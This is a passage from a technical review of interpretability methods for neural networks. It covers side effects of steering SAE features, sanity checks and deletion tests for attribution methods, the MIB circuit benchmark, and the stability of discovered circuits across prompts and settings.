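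Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a cleaner change of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, where the model began to speak as "we". They found no other coherent switch among the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen. They attribute this to the text already breaking down at the strengths that change its style, so the result doesn't show that such switches are rare. Standard checks for loops and unusually short answers missed much of this breakdown, so a feature can seem to steer well even when the text has become repetitive.

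Changing several features together can also have effects that changing each one alone does not. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features left the model able to write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. Suppressing all three at the same coefficient replaced much of the content with placeholder text. The combined change to the activations was nearly twice as large, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed, but in only 6 of 2,400 with the random directions. The effect therefore depended on which features were suppressed as well as on the size of the change.

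### How far prediction can replace intervention

Duan concludes that the side effects of steering are predictable, while Hoang and colleagues argue that even an interpretable feature with a real effect may lack a stable direction for steering. These conclusions are compatible, because it is easier to rank features by the consistency of their effects than to predict what each effect will be. In Duan's results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, even the features predicted to be clean had a stability of only about 0.2.

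The evidence on co-activation conflicts more directly. Co-activation improved the predictions in the small test by Goel and colleagues, who used it to adjust known connections, but Khan and colleagues found that it contributed little on its own. Their measure of co-activation was weak, because in their best-performing setting 59 of the 75 features never fired on the 99 prompts they used to calculate it. The result might be different with a larger set of prompts.

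Crowding made features easier to steer in the Gemma models but was associated with more side effects in GPT-2 small. Choosing features because they respond to small pushes may therefore also mean choosing features with more side effects. Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, so their results can't show whether this happens in the models they tested.

It is also unclear how much a small trial intervention adds. Arad and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use one to choose features for steering. But in one of the settings Khan and colleagues tested, the change in refusals at a coefficient of 1 predicted the required coefficient less well than crowding did (a rank correlation of -0.34, compared with -0.44 for crowding). A small intervention may barely change how often a model refuses, which makes the measurement noisy. Wang and colleagues use next-word probabilities, which can show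 much smaller changes.

Forecasting still requires interventions, since Duan's regression had to learn from features whose side effects were already known. The best predictors also changed from model to model, so a new model would probably need its own set of measurements. Forecasting can save work when there are thousands of features to screen. For three to five similar features, as in the groups that Goel and colleagues assembled, steering each one on the prompts of interest and measuring what happens is simpler.

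## Checking that a measure is valid

A measure can be valid for one question and invalid for another. For example, the correlation of 0.485 between T = ReLU(x1 - 1) and x2 correctly describes how closely they vary together, but not the effect of changing x2 on T, which is zero. The first step is therefore to write down the question and what result would show that the measure is wrong.

It makes sense to test a measure first on networks where we already know how the inputs and features influence one another, then check that it responds to the network's weights at all. The next step is to test it with removals and interventions in the network of interest, and the last is to repeat the whole measurement with new data and settings. Passing all these checks doesn't guarantee that the measure will work on another network.

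### Networks with known answers

T, V and C are already tests of this kind. For example, any measure of effect should give x2 a score of zero for T.

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four larger networks, all LSTMs, by hand. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. Hao tested five attribution methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and occlusion, which sets one symbol's input to zero.

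One network classifies strings by whether they contain more a's than b's, adding to a counter for each a and subtracting for each b. The a's should therefore get positive scores and the b's negative scores of about the same size. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both gave this result. The plain gradient gave every symbol a score of zero, but only because Hao represented each symbol by two numbers and added their gradients, which were equal and opposite and so cancelled.

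Another task is to detect certain pairs of letters in order, such as an a with a b somewhere after it. Hao expected both a's and the b in the string "aacb" to get credit. In a network that solves the task with counters, occlusion gave both a's a score of zero, because removing one still leaves the other. Hao counts this as an error, but zero is the correct effect of removing one a, and a known answer is a fair test only if it describes the same quantity as the measure.

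Hao also built a network that gives the same answers by moving through a fixed set of states. Setting a symbol to zero sends this network back to its starting state, so occlusion measured the effect of resetting the network instead of the effect of removing the symbol. All five methods did badly on this network. But hand-built weights can be much more extreme than trained ones, and in a fourth network saturation reduced every gradient to zero. These results show how the methods can fail, but not how often they fail on trained networks.

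A trained network can also have known answers if we choose its inputs. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to pass 32 features through eight hidden units, with each feature equal to zero on 95 per cent of inputs. It represented 22 features well and dropped the ten least important. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 decoder directions on the hidden activations, compared each of the 22 features with the closest direction, ignoring sign, and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 as a match.

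To test a match between an SAE feature and a target feature, Bal gave the network 500 inputs on which only the target feature was present. Bal first checked whether the SAE feature fired, then ablated it and compared the drop in the target feature's output with the average change in the other outputs. This ratio is the specificity of the ablation. In the steering test, Bal forced the SAE feature on when the target was absent and measured specificity in the same way.

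| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Matched at 0.90 or above | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matched, but never fires | 2 | 3 |
| Median specificity of ablation | 134 | 68 |
| Median specificity of steering | 38 | 17 |

The medians include matches to features that the network had dropped, two in the good SAE and three in the degraded one. The five matches that never fired had cosine similarities of 0.986 or higher, so an SAE feature could match a feature's direction almost perfectly and still never fire.

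All five have the same explanation. The network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE used a single decoder direction for both features in a pair. Its encoder outputs only positive values, so it fires for one feature and never for the second. Steering by a negative amount still raised the output of the second, with specificities of 143 to 310. Ablating and steering the same SAE feature can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. We could detect these cases without any intervention by keeping the sign of the cosine similarity, which was about -1.

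The abstract overstates the result of an earlier run of the experiment. It states that up to 77 per cent of features passing the 0.90 bar in the degraded SAE were inert. That figure is 17 inert features out of all 22 matches, and only one of the 17 passed the bar. The degraded SAE matched about 11 per cent of features in the first run and 82 per cent in the second, so the second run is hardly a repeat of the first. The audit covers one small network and two SAEs. Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 small with 83 concepts and a lower bar of 0.5. One of the seven matches found there never fired, but seven matches are too few to estimate a rate.

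### Scrambling the weights

A measure of influence in a trained network should change if we replace the weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). As Hao describes it, the test tracks how the scores change as we randomise the layers one after another. If the scores barely change, they contain little information about what the network learned.

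Gradient times input can look insensitive to a network's weights if a test compares only the ranking of the scores and not the scores themselves. Suppose three inputs are 8, 1 and 0, with gradients of 0.5, 1 and 2, so the scores are 4, 1 and 0. If scrambling the weights changes the gradients to 1, 2 and 0.5, the scores double to 8, 2 and 0. The ranking stays the same, even though the order of the gradients has changed, because the sizes of the inputs determine it.

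Later work has questioned how much the test can show. In 2021, Yona and Greenfeld argued that the choice of task can confound the result, so an apparent failure may be due to the images rather than the method. In 2023, Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomising from the output backwards leaves the earlier layers intact. Units with large activations are then still likely to contribute strongly to the output, so a valid measure should keep some of its original pattern. They also showed that uninformative scores can do well on the test. Pure noise, for example, does well because its values before and after randomisation are uncorrelated.

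A measure can respond to the weights without measuring influence. Changing the weight on x1 in T from 1 to -1 changes the correlation between T and x2 from 0.485 to -0.485, so correlation passes the test even though x2 never affects T. The test can reject measures that don't depend on the network, but it can't rank those that pass.

### Removing what the measure ranks highest

If a measure has found the inputs that matter, removing them should change the output. A deletion curve shows the output as we remove inputs from highest score to lowest. With a good ranking, the output falls early. An insertion curve starts with everything removed and restores the highest-scoring inputs first, so the output should rise early. Researchers often summarise each curve by the area under it.

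The deletion and insertion curves measure different things when inputs are redundant. For C = min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), with absent inputs set to zero, the deletion curve is 1, 1, 0 and the insertion curve is 0, 1, 1. Neither curve changes if we swap x1 and x2, so neither can show which input should rank higher.

The replacement value can also determine which ranking of the inputs scores better. Suppose the output is x1 + x2, the inputs are 3 and 2, and their averages over the data are 2.5 and 0. Replacing x1 with zero lowers the output by 3, and replacing x2 with zero lowers it by 2, so ranking x1 first scores better. If each input is replaced with its average instead, the drops are 0.5 and 2, and ranking x2 first scores better.

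| Order of removal | Replaced by zero | Replaced by the average |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 4.5, 2.5 |
| x2, then x1 | 5, 3, 0 | 5, 3, 2.5 |

Ranking x1 first gives the better deletion curve when deleted inputs are replaced with zeros, but ranking x2 first gives the better curve when they are replaced with averages. A deletion score therefore tests a measure only relative to the chosen replacement, and it gives higher scores to measures that use the same replacement.

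Hao avoided this problem on the letter-pair task by deleting symbols from the string, which always leaves a valid string. The test deleted the highest-scoring symbol, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no pair remained. The table gives the average share of the string deleted, so lower is better.

| Method | Network with counters | Network with states |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
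| Plain gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible order | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients scored close to the best possible on one network and about as badly as a random order on the other, although both networks give the same answers on every string. A good result on one architecture is therefore weak evidence that a measure will work on another.

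Replacing inputs can also produce examples unlike any in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) as a remedy in 2019. In this method, we replace the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with a fixed value, train a new network on the altered images and measure how far its accuracy falls. The altered test images then resemble the data the new network was trained on.

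But retraining produces a new network, which may use different inputs from the original. If x2 is an exact copy of x1, the new network can compute T from x2 after we remove x1, so accuracy doesn't fall. ROAR would then rate x1 as unimportant, even though the original network used only x1. ROAR measures how much information the remaining inputs contain, so it is better suited to studying the data than to studying one trained network. The values that replace the removed inputs can also still affect the result. If the removed pixels form the outline of a digit, a new network can read the digit from the outline, unless the fill matches the background.

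Infidelity, from a 2019 paper by Yeh and colleagues, compares predicted changes with actual ones and needs no retraining. If φ is a vector of scores per unit of input, and we subtract a random change δ from the input x, the infidelity is

E[(δ·φ - (f(x) - f(x - δ)))²].

Infidelity is the average squared error when we use the scores to predict how far the output falls after we subtract a change δ from the input. For T at x1 = 1.5, if we subtract 1.5, the gradient of 1 has a squared error of 1, while the average gradient of 1/3 from integrated gradients has no error. If we subtract only 0.25, the gradient is exact and the score of 1/3 has a squared error of 0.028. Which measure does best therefore depends on the changes we choose. If δ is Gaussian noise, Stein's lemma implies that the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, which SmoothGrad estimates, has the lowest infidelity.

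### Agreement with held-out interventions

The most direct way to check a measure that will guide interventions is to use it to predict their effects, then carry them out on inputs that weren't used to choose or tune the measure. A built-in warning can't replace this check, since the reliability score for attribution patching is zero for T even when the estimate is three times too large.

How we compare the predictions with the results also matters. Many papers report a rank correlation, which tests only whether the predicted effects are in the right order. The table gives the measured effects of steering five hypothetical features, and the effects predicted by two hypothetical methods.

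| Feature | Measured effect | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | -0.10 | 3.0 | -0.25 |
| 4 | -0.20 | 2.0 | -0.15 |
| 5 | -0.40 | 1.0 | -0.35 |
| **Rank correlation** | | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| **Correct signs** | | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| **Average absolute error** | | 2.98 | 0.07 |

Method A has a perfect rank correlation and an ordinary correlation of 0.98. But it predicts that steering with feature 3 will raise the output by 3, when the output falls by 0.1. A shortlist of its two largest predictions would also miss feature 5, which has the second-largest effect. Method B ranks the features slightly less accurately but is far more useful. Reporting the share of correct signs and the average error alongside the correlation would show this difference, as would a scatter plot with the line of exact agreement.

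The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard version of this check for circuits, with four tasks that include name-copying, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Entrants submit either a circuit or a score for each connection. The organisers then use a private test set, keeping the top-ranked connections and setting the rest to their values on a contrasting prompt. For the name-copying task, the test set contains names and objects absent from the public data.

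At each circuit size, the benchmark measures

faithfulness = (m(circuit) - m(empty)) / (m(model) - m(empty)),

where m is a difference between two answers' logits and "empty" means that every connection has its contrasting value. If m is 3 for the whole model, -1 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit, its faithfulness is 3/4.

Mueller and colleagues summarise the curve of faithfulness against circuit size in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. If faithfulness is 1.5 at half the sizes and 0.5 at the rest, the ratio is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but the distance is 0.5. The distance is therefore the better guide to whether a circuit explains what the model does. A circuit can get a high ratio by leaving out components that oppose the answer.

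*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later round of entries from November 2025. One entry resampled the training data and dropped connections whose scores changed sign between samples. Another scored whole paths from input to output. The table gives some of the distances from both papers. Its last column gives results from a separate test, in which Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how often a true connection outranked a false one.

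| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not tested | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Dropping unstable signs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | not tested |
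| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | not tested | not tested |

Arad and colleagues describe all the entries as better than or comparable to the strongest earlier methods, but the table doesn't support this in every case. Dropping unstable signs gave the best result on Qwen but did much worse than plain attribution patching on multiple-choice questions with Llama. Scoring whole paths did well on GPT-2 and poorly on Qwen.

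The most surprising result in the table is that exact patching did worse than random scores on the known circuit, even though it measures each connection's actual effect. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. They also note that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many are replaced at once, which is how the benchmark evaluates a circuit.

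The benchmark also favours methods that use the same type of replacement as it does. On the GPT-2 name task, attribution patching had a distance of 0.03 when it used contrasting prompts and 0.29 when it used averages. Someone interested in mean ablation would need to rerun the comparison with averages.

Another part of the benchmark tests claims about where a model stores a concept, such as the 1 that we carry when adding 17 and 25. The organisers replace the values of the proposed features with their values from 30 + 47, which involves no carrying, and check whether the model answers 32 instead of 42. In Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, this succeeded 54 per cent of the time with directions trained for the purpose, 47 per cent with selected single neurons and 38 per cent with selected SAE features.

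A newer entry used a more flexible nonlinear map and did better on related tasks, but Arad and colleagues warn that such maps can find concepts that aren't in the model. A useful control would be to train the same kind of map on a network with scrambled weights. If it succeeded there too, its success on the real model would be weak evidence of what that model had learned.

### Stability across prompts, seeds and settings

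A measure that passes a validity check on one dataset may give a different result on another. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested this for attribution patching and its variants, mainly EAP-IG, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B.

With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a typical connection's effect across prompts was about half the mean effect. With attribution patching, it was often larger than the mean. Part of the instability is therefore real variation in the network's behaviour, and the approximation used in attribution patching adds to it.

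To see how this affects circuits, they used bootstrapping: they drew 100 new datasets from the existing prompts with replacement and repeated the entire analysis on each. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 12 have an index of 12/28, or 0.43.

The average index was 0.56 with bootstrapping, 0.79 with fresh datasets from a wider source and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement task, so each average covers a different mix of tasks, and the averages don't show that circuits are more robust to paraphrasing than to resampling.

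The circuits also depended on the settings. On the name-copying task in the instruction-tuned Llama, seven reasonable configurations produced circuits of 3 to 12 connections, and some had almost no overlap with the most typical one. The result looks worse than it is, for two reasons. First, a circuit of 3 connections and one of 12 can't have an index above 0.25, even if the larger contains the smaller. Second, all seven circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Circuits that fail to reproduce the model's answers are likely to differ from one another, so we should check faithfulness before stability.

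Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of 20 connections each must share at least 18 to score above 0.8. This threshold is useful for reporting, but the index counts a connection with a tiny effect the same as one with a large effect, so two circuits could score below 0.8 and still share every connection that has a large effect.

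*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces some of the instability to how EAP-IG combines gradients. Like integrated gradients, EAP-IG multiplies a total change by an average gradient. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change at that step. Suppose an activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps and rises to 2 during the second, while the gradient is 5 at the first step and 1 at the second. EAP-IG gives 2 × 3 = 6, although the activation didn't change while the gradient was large. The new method gives 0 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 2. When the researchers drew new samples of prompts, the new method's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

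The circuits found for a task can differ between phrasings. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb sentences in GPT-2 small, and the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits barely overlapped. They found similar differences on the other tasks. The high overlap that Méloux and colleagues report under paraphrasing may partly reflect averaging over many prompts, which hides such groups. In one case, a patch meant to encourage plural verbs, using a circuit taken from another sentence, made the model favour singular ones. A claim about a task therefore needs testing on templates that were not used to find the circuit.

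Some apparent instability comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose changing the prompt moves the full model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The circuit's faithfulness is the second change divided by the first, or 21, which looks very poor even though the two changes differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores on single sentences usually came from dividing by a very small number. Reporting the difference instead of the ratio avoids this problem.

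Random seeds need a separate check. A measure may depend on a seed through noise samples, the order in which it adds inputs, or the training of an SAE, as the large change in Bal's degraded SAE illustrates. Rerunning the measure with several seeds on the same network shows how much the result depends on the measure's own randomness. Retraining the network tests the broader claim that networks of this kind tend to work in the same way. Méloux and colleagues varied the data and settings but didn't retrain the models, so their results don't test that claim.

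### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. A shorter list can also cover correlations, gradients and interventions. The example in the table is the claim that x1 affects T, and it uses 10,000 new draws of the correlated inputs throughout.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Association, local response, finite effect or share | How much does T change when we remove x1? |
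| Target | The exact number measured, with its units | The activation of T |
| Data | Which inputs, how many, and whether they helped choose the source or tune the measure | 10,000 new draws, none used before |
| Change | Size, direction, position, and what we recompute or hold fixed | Set x1 to 0, hold x2 fixed and recompute T |
| Baseline | The reference or replacement value and the reason for it, since another value can change the result | 0, the average of x1 |
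| Controls | The same procedure where the effect should be absent, or on matched random directions | Set x2 to 0 instead, which changes T by 0 |
| Uncertainty | Spread across inputs, and across resamples, seeds and settings where these apply | Average change of -0.083 ± 0.005 (95 per cent interval), and no change on 84 per cent of inputs |
| Refuting intervention | A result, chosen in advance, that would have shown the claim to be false | Raise x1 from 0 to 2 with x2 fixed; if T stays at 0, the claim is false |
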